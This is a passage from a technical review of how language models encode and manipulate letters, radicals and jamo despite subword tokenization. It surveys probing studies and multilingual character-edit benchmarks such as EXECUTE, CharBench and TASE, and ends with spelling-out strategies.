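Breaking the link between meaning and spelling removed most of the letter information the probe could detect. The last row shows the results for scrambled text, which has no vocabulary or grammar to learn. On this text, the probe did no better than guessing with whole words as tokens but reached 58.2% with BPE tokens, so the tokenizer itself must reveal something about letters.

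Scrambled text also gave a higher score than fixed random strings. Sato and Sasano do not explain this difference, but it may arise because fixed strings recur, so BPE can turn the common ones into whole tokens, while scrambled words almost never repeat, so the tokenizer splits nearly all of them and gives the model more splits to learn from.

#### What the merge rules reveal

The way a tokenizer splits a word can carry information about its letters. For example, suppose a tokenizer splits the invented word abcd using the merge rules ␣+a, b+c, c+d, ␣a+b, bc+d and ␣a+bc, in that order, where ␣ is the space before the word. The table compares this tokenizer with one that ranks c+d above b+c.

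| Stage | b+c ranks higher | c+d ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ␣·a·b·c·d | ␣·a·b·c·d |
| Join ␣ and a | ␣a·b·c·d | ␣a·b·c·d |
| Join the higher-ranked pair | ␣a·bc·d | ␣a·b·cd |
| Final merge | ␣a·bcd | ␣ab·cd |

The first tokenizer keeps b and c together, so a token ending in b rarely comes directly before a token starting with c. The second splits them. The model receives only token numbers, but it can learn from their order which tokens tend to follow which. With the first tokenizer, tokens that start with c all rarely follow tokens that end in b, and this shared pattern can make the vectors of the tokens starting with c similar in a way that a probe detects.

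Sato and Sasano checked this with an artificial tokenizer. Its vocabulary held every string of one to three letters, with and without a leading space, and its merge rules were shuffled. On scrambled text, the probe reached 62.4% accuracy. When they then replaced every token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the pattern of neighbouring tokens, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

The results by position fit the explanation well and show that merge rules mainly reveal the letters at a token's edges. For tokens at the start of a word, accuracy was 90.6% for the third letter, which lies next to the cut, and 49.8% for the first letter, which always follows a space. For tokens later in a word, the middle letter was the hardest.

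#### Spelling patterns, meaning and length

English spelling restricts which letters can follow which. "Ck", for example, rarely starts a word and usually follows a short vowel. To isolate this clue, Sato and Sasano ignored the merge rules and cut normal text into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent·erp·ris·e. The probe scored 80.3% on blocks inside words and 50.1% on blocks at the start of words, which have no earlier letters to constrain them. Under BPE, it scored 75.3% on short tokens at the start of words, and Sato and Sasano attribute the extra 25 points to merge rules. That explanation seems too simple. A first block also restricts the block after it, and many short words such as "the" have a clear grammatical role, so it is odd that the probe did no better than chance on blocks at the start of words.

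Meaning contributes to probe accuracy because some words, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", share both letters and a sense of sliding. A probe for "l" could learn to recognize the sense instead of the letter. When the training and test sets had no letter pairs like "sl" in common, accuracy fell from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. Removing word endings from the training text had a similar effect, which agrees with the grammar results of Kaushal and Mahowald.

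The clearest pattern concerns token length:

| Letters in the token | 3 or fewer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 80.4% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Within each group, tokens with and without the letter are equally long on the whole, so the probe can't use length as a hint. But a long token has more letters to fit into one vector and tends to be rarer. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and earlier findings on frequency conflict. Itzhak and Levy recovered the spelling of frequent tokens more often, while Kaushal and Mahowald found letters slightly easier to detect in rare ones.

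NanoGPT is small, and the same probe recovers far more character information from GPT-J, so larger models may rely on other sources. Sato and Sasano also did not remove the word lists and explicit spelling rules that ordinary web text contains. Still, models seem to get much of the spelling they need for prediction from plain text. Itzhak and Levy gave RoBERTa-Large embeddings that already encoded spelling, and within 1,000 training steps it predicted no better than a model without them. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports gains from adding character information to embeddings.

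### Stored letters and letters worked out later

Detecting a "t" somewhere in a token is different from detecting that it comes first. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters of English tokens. They tested the embeddings of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For the first three models, the first-letter probe was right more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later letter. For Amber, accuracy was much lower even on the first letter.

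Yet the models could spell. After three examples, Llama 3 spelled 94.41% of the tokens without a mistake, so the missing information about letters had to come from somewhere else in the network. To find it, Hiraoka and Inui stopped a model partway through a spelling. When the prompt ended with "token : t o", they probed each layer for the next letter, k. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer, slightly less than halfway through Llama 3. In the last layers the probe was almost always right.

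Two further checks suggest how this happens. The first examined attention, the mechanism models use to bring information from one position in the text to another. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled peaked at the breakthrough layer, so the model may be retrieving the token's letters there. The second check disabled neurons in Llama 3. Disabling the 100 neurons with the most influence on a third or later letter damaged spelling more than disabling those for the first or second letter. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the model was using those neurons.

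The comparison between embeddings and later layers is not quite fair, though. The embedding probe must identify the third letter from the embedding alone, while the later probe uses a vector the model computed after processing "t o". Some of the later probe's success may come from the model predicting a likely next letter, such as "k" or "p" after "to".

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a model stores about a word from what appears only when the model is asked. They probed 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using English words of three to nine letters. One prompt was a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Another posed a question as an unfinished sentence, 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. Probes on the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence measured the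 stored information. Probes on the question's final token, just before the answer, measured what the question added.

They also used a stricter baseline than always guessing the most common letter. It was the best prediction that simple classifiers could make from facts such as the word's length or which letters it contains, regardless of order. The choice of baseline changed the conclusions. With three examples in the prompt but the question missing, about half of the last-letter signal at the answer position seemed to remain when measured against guessing the most common letter, but none remained when measured against the stricter baseline.

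In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters beyond that baseline. The embeddings already held 73% of this signal for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent one, but only 53% to 56% for the first letter. The stored signal did not grow reliably with model size.

The question added a second signal, at the answer position, and this one did grow with model size. For the last letter, the answer position in Qwen3-0.6B scored 25.7 percentage points above the baseline, less than the 30.7 for the word's own tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the answer position reached 43.4 points and the word's tokens 34.4. The growth came from the second half of the network. About 70% of the last-letter effect required asking for the last letter, while a different question about the word's characters contributed only 8%.

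The word's tokens, by contrast, held almost no information about its length above the baseline. After the question and three examples, the length could be read at the answer position by a margin of 38.3 points over the baseline. The models evidently work out the length when asked.

The two studies seem to disagree about the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui found it the easiest to read from embeddings, whereas Acharya and colleagues found that the embedding held a smaller share of the signal for the first letter than for the last. The choice of words may explain the difference. Hiraoka and Inui used only single tokens, while many of the words Acharya and colleagues used could have several. A test word can then end in the same token as a training word, and a probe could get the last letter right by recognizing that token, without any information about letters. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge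 this possibility, and it means their figure of about 70% for the embedding's share may be too high. They also leave open what the late signal is. The model may compute the letter, combine information from several tokens, or just convert stored information into a form that a simple probe can read.

### Chinese characters, Korean syllables and byte tokens

A Chinese character has no letters, but it has a pronunciation and usually contains smaller components, called radicals. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) probed for pronunciation, using 2,300 characters with a single reading and shuffled labels as a control. In Qwen2.5-7B, a character's tone was already quite readable from its embedding. The opening consonant and the rest of the syllable were much less readable from the embedding, but became much more so in deeper layers. This resembles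 the English results, where part of the information is in the embedding and the rest appears in later layers.

A classifier could detect tone in the same model's internal vectors, but the model made little use of it. When the model had to tell true homophones from characters that differed only in tone, it was right 54.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Pushing its internal vectors towards a different tone also changed its output much less than pushing them towards a different opening consonant. A probe in any language could likewise detect information that the model hardly uses.

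Radicals are harder to recover when a character is missing from the vocabulary. *CNM-BERT* (2026) reports that models with only token information scored at most 7.4 out of 100 when probed for the radicals of such characters. A model that also received a description of each character's parts scored 56.1. The token-only models had no fallback for unknown characters, so their scores are a worst case.

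A tokenizer with byte fallback does give a model a hint about a character's radical. Unicode arranges most Chinese characters by radical, so characters with the same radical tend to share their first one or two bytes, as Haslett (2025) points out in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*. For example, 江 (river) and 池 (pond) both contain the water radical and begin with E6 B1. If a tokenizer splits them after the second byte, they share a token that happens to correspond to water. But the byte boundaries don't follow the radicals exactly. 氧 (oxygen) and 永 (forever) also share their first two bytes, E6 B0, although dictionaries list them under different radicals.

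Misleading token boundaries affect alphabetic languages too. Haslett found that tokens misaligned with suffixes led GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 to miscategorize words in 12 European languages. The models apparently treated accidental fragments as meaningful parts of words.

Korean bytes should be more informative, because Unicode orders Hangul syllables by their first jamo. The syllable 둘 (*dul*, "two") is EB 91 98 in UTF-8, and all 64 syllables that begin with EB 91 start with the consonant ㄷ. With byte fallback, the first two bytes would therefore identify the first jamo of 둘, whereas a single token for the whole syllable would not. The encoding alone doesn't show that models use this information. *SCRIPT* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) added information about jamo to the embeddings of existing Korean models and improved all of them on language tasks, which suggests that the models had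 not learned everything useful from ordinary tokens.

Before it can use bytes in this way, a model has to learn which bytes belong together. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tracked this during training. The model's general text prediction levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, but learning to produce valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion. The model also built common characters correctly more often than rare ones. A model can therefore seem well trained and still assemble characters incorrectly, particularly the rare ones that are most likely to need byte fallback.

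### What this implies for finely split languages

If letters are easier to read in short tokens, models should spell better in languages that tokenizers split into smaller pieces, such as Hindi under OpenAI's older tokenizer. This is an inference, because the controlled training by Sato and Sasano used only English, as did the layer-by-layer studies by Hiraoka and Inui and by Acharya and colleagues.

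Evidence from other scripts is limited and mixed. AraBERT's high score fits the idea, since its tokens are shorter. In Multilingual BART, however, Devanagari and Arabic letters were slightly harder to detect than Latin ones. Kaushal and Mahowald did not control for token length in that comparison, so it is inconclusive.

The advantage is most plausible where each token covers exactly one letter, because spelling is then mostly copying. When tokens are smaller than a letter, the model first has to put each letter together from its bytes.

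Splitting words into very small pieces may also weaken the clues from meaning that mattered so much in the English experiments, because a byte that occurs in thousands of unrelated words can't have much meaning to link to its spelling. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) found that GPT-4's tokens carried little information about meaning in non-Latin scripts, and that GPT-4o's tokens carried more.

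Even when every letter has its own token, a model still has to combine information about the letters for tasks that involve the whole word. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by probing the last token of a string for how many times each character occurred in the whole string. The counts were hard to read from the last token's embedding, which contains no information about the tokens before it, but became much easier to read within the first two or three layers. They were easier to read for normal words than for misspelled ones, and hardest for random letters.

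The model did better on familiar words than on random letters, even though random letters usually break into short tokens, so token length is not all that matters. Perhaps the model had already learned the spelling of each familiar word as a unit. In a language that is both split into short tokens and rare in the training text, individual letters would be easy to identify, but the model would know few familiar words to help put them together.

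## Spelling and substitution tests across languages

If letters are easier to recover from short tokens, a model should edit words more accurately in Amharic than in English. Benchmarks with the same exercises in several languages can test this. The most detailed of them was developed from an English test.

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on common English words. It paired most exercises on letters with the same exercise on words. For example, a model had to delete a letter from a word and also delete a word from a sentence. A model that can delete the word but not the letter can follow a deletion instruction, so its difficulty must be with letters.

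The models spelled words out almost perfectly, but Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. Most models also did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third, although nearly all could usually tell which was closer in meaning. A Russian version of the test gave similar results.

### How EXECUTE works

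EXECUTE, which Edman and colleagues published in May 2025, extends CUTE to Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian alongside English. They used Google Translate to translate 5,000 short English stories written by GPT-4, then drew the test words and sentences from the results. Fluent speakers confirmed that most translations were grammatical and kept the original meaning, though the tests don't depend on perfect translations. A segmentation program marked the word boundaries in Chinese and Japanese.

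The instructions are in English for every language, because Russian instructions had not improved Russian scores in CUTE. Each prompt includes four solved examples in the language being tested. At least two of them contain a repeated letter, to show that the model must change every occurrence. The Chinese prompts are exempt because Chinese words are so short that they rarely repeat a character.

There are twelve tasks, seen here with English examples:

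| Exercise | On characters | On words |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "there" → "t h e r e" | – |
| Inverse spelling | "t h e r e" → "there" | – |
| Contains | Is there a "c" in "there"? No | Is there a "the" in "the sky is blue"? Yes |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" → "thebreb" | Add "is" after every "the" → "the is sky is blue" |
| Deletion | Delete every "e" → "thr" | Delete every "the" → "sky is blue" |
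| Substitution | Replace every "e" with "a" → "thara" | Replace every "the" with "is" → "is sky is blue" |
| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" → "rhete" | Swap "the" and "is" → "is sky the blue" |

Inverse spelling means joining letters into a word, not writing the word backwards. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the two "contains" tasks and about 0% on the rest.

Scores on a single task can depend heavily on the choice of words and examples. Llama 3.1 8B had similar averages on the Russian version of CUTE (53.9) and the Russian part of EXECUTE (51.0), but its inverse spelling score was 74.1 in CUTE and 37.9 in EXECUTE.

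### Characters per token and scores

The table shows results for Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from December 2024. "Character edits" is the average of insertion, deletion, substitution and swapping on characters, and "word edits" is the same average for words. Characters per token is an average over the tokenizers of all the models in EXECUTE, so it only approximates the figure for Llama 3.3.

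| Language | Characters per word | Characters per token | All twelve tasks | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 3.71 | 0.48 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Chinese | 1.51 | 1.20 | 79.7 | 94.3 | 51.1 |
| Japanese | 1.54 | 1.22 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 52.9 |
| Korean | 3.38 | 1.25 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 86.3 |
| Hindi | 3.66 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 35.1 |
| Arabic | 4.63 | 1.90 | 67.8 | 32.5 | 91.1 |
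| Russian | 5.06 | 2.14 | 67.8 | 29.2 | 88.9 |
| English | 4.04 | 3.05 | 75.2 | 36.3 | 95.6 |

The overall average doesn't follow token length. It falls from 96.4 in Amharic to 56.4 in Hindi, then rises to 75.2 in English, which has the longest tokens. But the average combines two skills, and scores for character edits alone fall steadily as tokens get longer, except that English scores higher than Arabic and Russian. This may be because English words are shorter or because the model was trained on more English.

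Qwen 2.5 32B, released by Alibaba in 2024, follows the same pattern less closely. It scores between 64 and 95 on character edits in the five languages with at most 1.31 characters per token, and between 31 and 38 in the other three.

Word length probably explains some of the differences between languages. Swapping two characters is easy when the word has only two, which must help in Chinese and Japanese. Chinese and Korean scores differ by 36 points even though the two languages have nearly the same number of characters per token. But word length can't explain the differences between Amharic, Korean, Hindi and English, whose words all average 3.4 to 4.0 characters. Among these four, scores on character edits still fall from 96.4 to 36.3 as tokens get longer.

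Word edits are hardest in Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Edman and colleagues suggest that in Chinese and Japanese a word edit may require changing several tokens, whereas a character edit often changes just one. This doesn't explain why word edits are hard in Hindi. Hindi and Korean words take almost the same number of tokens (2.80 and 2.71 on average), but Llama 3.3 scored 35.1 on word edits in Hindi and 86.3 in Korean.

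The languages rank differently again on plain spelling. Llama 3.3 spelled out 99.5% of the English words and 96.7% of the Russian ones, but only 73.4% of the Korean and 71.3% of the Hindi. Yet it inserted a letter into English words correctly only 13.5% of the time. In CUTE, Edman and colleagues suspected that models spell well because spelling resembles something in their training data, while the edits are less familiar.

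Hindi spelling scores may also suffer because EXECUTE counts a letter and its attached marks as one character, so a model that writes vowel signs separately from their consonants gets the answer wrong. This problem largely disappears in inverse spelling, where the prompt has already divided the word. Llama 3.3 scored 92.9% on that task. The gap between the two tasks was even larger for Google's Gemma 2 27B, which correctly spelled 16.0% of the Hindi words and correctly joined 83.4%.

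Languages with similar token statistics provide further evidence that segmentation matters. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Edman and colleagues correlated scores on the twelve tasks between pairs of languages. Arabic and Russian, which have different scripts but similar ratios of characters, words and tokens, had a correlation of 0.92. English had correlations of 0.96 with German, 0.95 with Spanish and 0.85 with Xhosa, a language with much less training text. A high correlation means that the same tasks are easy or hard in both languages, but one language's scores can still be lower overall.

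### The pull of real words

The near-perfect Amharic scores were surprising because Amharic has the least training text of the eight languages. Edman and colleagues suspect that the lack of text helped by weakening the model's bias towards real words. In English, a model asked to add "b" after each "e" in "there" has to write "breb" after "the", even though "re" is far more likely in ordinary text.

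Researchers tested Llama 3.3 on two languages it had probably seen even less of, Tamazight and Santali. Both have scripts that no widely used language shares, so tokenizers break their text into bytes. The model averaged 95.6 on Tamazight and 95.2 on Santali.

The English test was then altered in two ways. One version used a cipher to replace each Latin letter with an Amharic one, which broke the letters into bytes and also made the words unrecognizable. The other kept the Latin letters but fed them to the model as single bytes, so the text was still recognizable English.

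| Llama 3.3 | Ordinary English | English as bytes | English in Amharic letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 99.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Inverse spelling | 99.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Contains character | 75.7 | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Insert character | 13.5 | 20.9 | 98.6 |
| Delete character | 67.5 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| Substitute character | 51.4 | 61.5 | 95.5 |
| Swap characters | 12.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 |
| Word edits, average of four | 95.6 | 4.4 | 96.8 |
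| All twelve tasks | 75.2 | 39.4 | 98.0 |

Separating the letters raised scores on every character edit by 7 to 16 points, but the overall average fell because scores on the word tasks dropped sharply. The cipher raised scores on all the character edits above 95. The gap between the two altered versions suggests that access to separate letters is not the only thing that matters. Edman and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the model's knowledge of English, and conclude that models need a way to temporarily set aside what they know about a language.

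The byte version is a flawed control, however, because Llama 3.3 almost never encounters English as separate bytes, except in oddly spaced text on social media. Its answers contained random capitals, extra spaces and endless repetition, and its score on word edits dropped from 95.6 to 4.4. The model's tendency to produce real words can't be the main cause of the drop, since it has the same tendency in ordinary English and does well there. The unfamiliar format must have caused much of the drop, and it may have lowered the scores on character edits too. Edman and colleagues expect that some training on English bytes would raise the scores considerably.

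Compared with ordinary English, the cipher both hides the words and separates the letters. A cleaner experiment would present unfamiliar words inside long tokens, but this is difficult because a tokenizer gives long tokens only to frequent strings. *Byte Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. Its token-based models spelled over 99% of random strings correctly but only 52% to 82% of real English words. The random strings contain no familiar words to interfere with spelling, but they also break into shorter tokens.

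Models that read bytes offer a better test, because they can be trained on English and still receive every letter as input. On English words, the byte models in *Byte Language Models* scored above 99% on all four character edits, so training on a language evidently doesn't prevent a model from editing its words. The pull toward familiar words may cause errors mainly in token-based models, where a familiar word is also a single token that is easy to produce.

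Edman and Fraser, two of the three researchers behind EXECUTE, now attribute more of its results to tokenization. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), they write that reading Amharic as bytes may itself have made the edits easier, and that these scripts are also less subject to word-level bias. Their experiment supports this. They trained small English models on the same text, then on CUTE exercises alone. A 12-layer model with an ordinary tokenizer reached 35.5%, and one that read bytes reached 94.0%.

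Not knowing a language doesn't guarantee a high score either. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged only 41.9 on Amharic and spelled out 0.9% of the words. In all five model families, the larger model did better on Amharic than the smaller one, although it presumably knew at least as much of the language. To edit Amharic letters, a model has to keep groups of three bytes together, and Qwen 2.5 7B apparently hadn't learned to do this reliably. Edman and colleagues predict that Amharic scores will decline as models train on more Amharic text, but EXECUTE does not test this by training one model on increasing amounts of Amharic.

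### One tokenizer, very different scores

Qwen 2.5 averaged 43.5 on Hindi with 7 billion parameters and 86.2 with 32 billion. Both sizes evidently use the same tokenizer, since Edman and colleagues count five tokenizers for their five model families. The Hindi words would then have been split identically for both models, so the tokenizer cannot explain the difference in their scores.

In Hindi, scores rose from 39.4 to 80.7 on character edits and from 21.7 to 90.6 on word edits. The improvement was much larger than in English, where the average rose from 62.1 to 77.3. A tokenizer can make a task easier or harder to learn, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the score.

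Comparing model families suggests that tokenization still has some influence. Judging by Serval's measurements of closely related tokenizers, Qwen splits Hindi most finely, followed by Llama and then Gemma. Among the small models, character-edit scores rise with finer splitting, from 30.8 for Gemma 2 9B to 36.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Among the larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 45.6, Llama 3.3 scored 48.9, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 80.7. But the families also differ in training data and method, so this is weak evidence.

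Some of the Hindi results seem to reflect problems with the form of the answers. Gemma 2 scored 62.3 on word substitution with 9 billion parameters but 15.9 with 27 billion, and the larger model is unlikely to be that much less capable. In CUTE, Edman and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may reject answers that a person would accept but that don't match the pattern in the examples. This could partly explain the drop, although they don't check the Hindi answers for this problem.

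Training can also raise scores without any change to the tokenizer. *Bolmo* (2025) reports that the EXECUTE average of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 55.1 to 69.2 after continued training on a mix in which character exercises made up about 0.04% of the text. The multilingual average rose even though all of these exercises were in English. This means that models struggle partly because they lack practice with this kind of instruction, and that practice in English carries over to other languages.

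#### Multi-LMentry and the problem of scoring

*Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on 25 very simple tasks, such as naming a word's first or last letter or saying which of two words is longer. Native speakers created the items separately for Basque, Brazilian Portuguese, Catalan, English, Galician, German, Italian, Korean and Spanish. Unlike EXECUTE, the benchmark gives the model no solved examples.

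Average accuracy was 59.9% in English, 47.1% in Spanish, 45.6% in Korean and 20.7% in German, the lowest of the nine languages. Moroni and colleagues suggest that German's compound words and flexible word order make even simple tasks harder. These averages include tasks about rhymes, numbers and categories, so they are weak evidence of how well models handle letters.

Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the first letter of Italian words 44.7% of the time and the last letter 42.4% of the time. ANITA, a version of the same model adapted to Italian, scored 97.8% and 88.7%. If the adaptation kept the original tokenizer, the tokenizer can't explain this large difference either.

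The difference may also come from how answers were scored rather than from spelling ability. Four other models of very different strengths scored between 33.1% and 33.7% on the first letter. The question comes in three phrasings, so scores this close to one third may mean that the scoring rules accepted these models' answers to only one phrasing. Moroni and colleagues score answers by matching them against text patterns, which agreed with human judges on 90.8% of English answers and 81.4% of Basque ones. Some of the apparent gap between languages could therefore come from the patterns scoring some languages more accurately than others.

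### Positions, counts and reversal

Tokenization affects how well models locate a letter in a word more than how well they count its occurrences. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested the two tasks separately, with questions about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from English text. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, to answer with a number and no written reasoning.

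| Question | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur, counting from 0? | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the word and its tokens. For counting a letter, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average) but a much stronger one with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31). For position questions, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer. In GPT-4o, the strongest model, this correlation was −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last, stronger than for any other property they measured.

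These effects are still modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position predicted errors on the first occurrence better than token length did. For position, the length of the token containing the letter mattered, but the number of tokens in the word, which is what fertility measures, hardly did.

Guessing may explain some of the counting results. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 counted letters at close to the chance rate of 33%. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same answer almost every time, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly. A model that always answers 1 is right only when the letter occurs once, however the tokenizer splits the word. This would produce the pattern in CharBench, where counting got worse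 as the true count went up.

CharBench covers only English, but EXECUTE's swapping task also depends on character positions, and its results are consistent with CharBench's. Llama 3.3 swapped characters correctly 93.7% of the time in Amharic, 92.1% in Chinese, 66.7% in Japanese, 44.0% in Korean, 22.2% in Hindi, 16.7% in Arabic, 13.6% in Russian and 12.7% in English. This ranking exactly matches the order of the languages from fewest to most characters per token. But the average rises only from 1.20 characters per token in Chinese to 1.31 in Hindi, far too little to explain a 70-point drop in accuracy, so word length and training must also contribute.

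To reverse a word, a model needs the position of every letter, and there is very little evidence on how well models do this across languages. CUTE, EXECUTE, Multi-LMentry, CharBench and TASE (a benchmark of Chinese, English and Korean) have no reversal task. *Bolmo* included reversal among its English exercises, but EXECUTE can't show whether that skill carried over to other languages.

Evidence from English suggests that access to letters is not enough for a model to manipulate them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* tested models whose token vectors included added spelling information. These models scored 5.9 points higher at naming the letter at a given position, but when asked to reverse a word, they consistently wrote it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw".

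The swapping results make it plausible that models would reverse Amharic words more easily than Russian ones, but reversal still needs its own test because it moves nearly all the letters in a word, while swapping changes only two.

### Radicals and jamo

Models do well on character edits in Chinese partly because the test treats each character as an indivisible unit. EXECUTE also includes exercises on the parts of characters. In one, the model splits 晚 (evening) into 日 (sun) and 免 (avoid), with a symbol showing that they stand side by side. In another, it puts the parts back together. Japanese kanji get the same exercises. In Korean, the model splits a syllable such as 둘 into its jamo, ㄷ, ㅜ and ㄹ, or combines them. In a third exercise, the model decides whether a character contains a given part, and guessing is right half the time.

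The table gives the highest score that any of the eleven models reached:

| Exercise | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a character into parts | 16.4 | 9.2 | 66.4 |
| Combine parts into a character | 22.8 | 20.3 | 63.9 |
| Does the character contain this part? | 81.1 | 86.4 | 96.6 |

Qwen 2.5 32B was the only model to split more than 4% of the Chinese characters correctly. Recognizing a single part is much easier, and meaning may help. Edman and colleagues point out that 樟 (camphor tree) contains 木 (tree) and 章 (chapter), and a model can probably guess the tree component from the character's meaning. This resembles the English probing results, where a word's meaning helped predict some of its letters.

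Korean scores are higher, perhaps because Hangul has a simpler structure or because split syllables appear more often in training text. They are still well below scores for ordinary English spelling. Larger models weren't always better. Llama 3.1 combined jamo correctly 41.7% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 24.5% with 70 billion.

In a separate Japanese exercise, models had to write the pronunciation of kanji in hiragana, a phonetic script. The characters' shapes don't show how to pronounce them, so the models had to have learned how each one sounds. Edman and colleagues found that the models generally understood the task but had not mastered it.

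#### TASE's comparison of Chinese, English and Korean

In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested over 30 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, including commercial ones, on ten tasks in Chinese, English and Korean. The tasks include counting the letters in a word, the radicals in a Chinese character or the jamo in a Korean syllable, and building characters from their parts. Other tasks go well beyond spelling, such as sorting sentences by length, solving riddles and recognizing characters drawn as grids of dots. Three native speakers per language provided a human baseline.

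| Average score | Chinese | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 87.5 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.4 | 45.0 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9 | 39.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 32.4 | 30.5 | 15.7 |

Zhao and colleagues report that models generally scored highest in English, then Chinese, then Korean. They attribute this to models training mostly on English, tokenizers suiting alphabets better, and Chinese and Korean characters having a more complex structure. The order has many exceptions. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and four other models, all from Chinese companies, scored higher in Chinese than in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 and several others did better in Korean than in Chinese. This suggests that the languages in the training data matter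 a great deal, but the comparison can't separate their effect from those of tokenizer and script.

The averages in TASE also deserve some caution, because it gives o3 an overall average of 65.6 when broken down by task and 74.6 by language, without explaining the difference. Not all of the weak results concern letters. One of o3's lowest scores, 31.6%, was for rearranging a sequence so that no item stayed next to a former neighbour. But it scored 75.5% at counting the parts of words and characters and 85.2% at splitting and combining them.

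TASE and EXECUTE appear to conflict because they test different units. In EXECUTE, Llama 3.3 edited Chinese and Korean characters much more accurately than English letters. The smallest unit in EXECUTE's main tasks is a Chinese character or a Korean syllable, which often corresponds to a token. TASE's component tasks test radicals and jamo, which an ordinary token hides just as it hides the letters of an English word.

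## Improving character skills without replacing the tokenizer

A model can spell nearly every English word and still fail to change one letter in it. Developers can fix much of this problem without a new tokenizer. They can have the model write out the letters before it edits them, which uses extra tokens every time, or teach it more about spelling during training, which mostly requires a one-time effort.

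### Spelling a word out before editing it

Suppose a user wants every "r" in "strawberry" replaced with "l". GPT-4's tokenizer cuts the word into str·aw·berry, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The model can work in three steps:

| Step | Text | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Start | str·aw·berry | – |
| Spell | s t r a w b e r r y | knowing the letters in each token |
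| Replace | s t l a w b e l l y | copying, with one exception |
| Join | stlawbelly | finding tokens that match the letters |

Putting spaces between the ten letters makes each one a separate token, so the model can attend to each letter directly when it makes the replacement. Spelling them out also gives the model a separate prediction for each letter. This helps because Hiraoka and Inui found that models retrieve much of a token's spelling in their middle and later layers. A model that answers immediately has to retrieve the letters, change them and choose the output tokens in far fewer predictions.

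Llama 3.3's scores in EXECUTE give a rough idea of how much a model could gain by spelling out a word, making the substitution, and then joining the letters. It spelled and joined almost all the English words correctly, and it made 95.5% of substitutions correctly when a cipher had separated the letters. If errors in the three steps are independent, the whole procedure should work about 95% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a direct answer.

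The final answer will usually be wrong if the model makes a mistake in the first step, when it spells out the word. If it spells "strawberry" as "s t r a w b e r y", it will answer "stlawbely" even if it correctly replaces each r with an l. In EXECUTE, Llama 3.3 got more than a quarter of the Korean and Hindi words wrong at this step. Some of the Hindi errors might be harmless, though, because a model that separates vowel signs from their consonants can reattach them when it joins the word.

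In other cases the choice of units changes the answer. For example, when asked to replace त with द in नमस्ते, a model that spells the word by code points finds a त and produces नमस्दे. A model that uses the current grapheme rules splits the word into न, म and स्ते, none of which is त, so it leaves the word unchanged.

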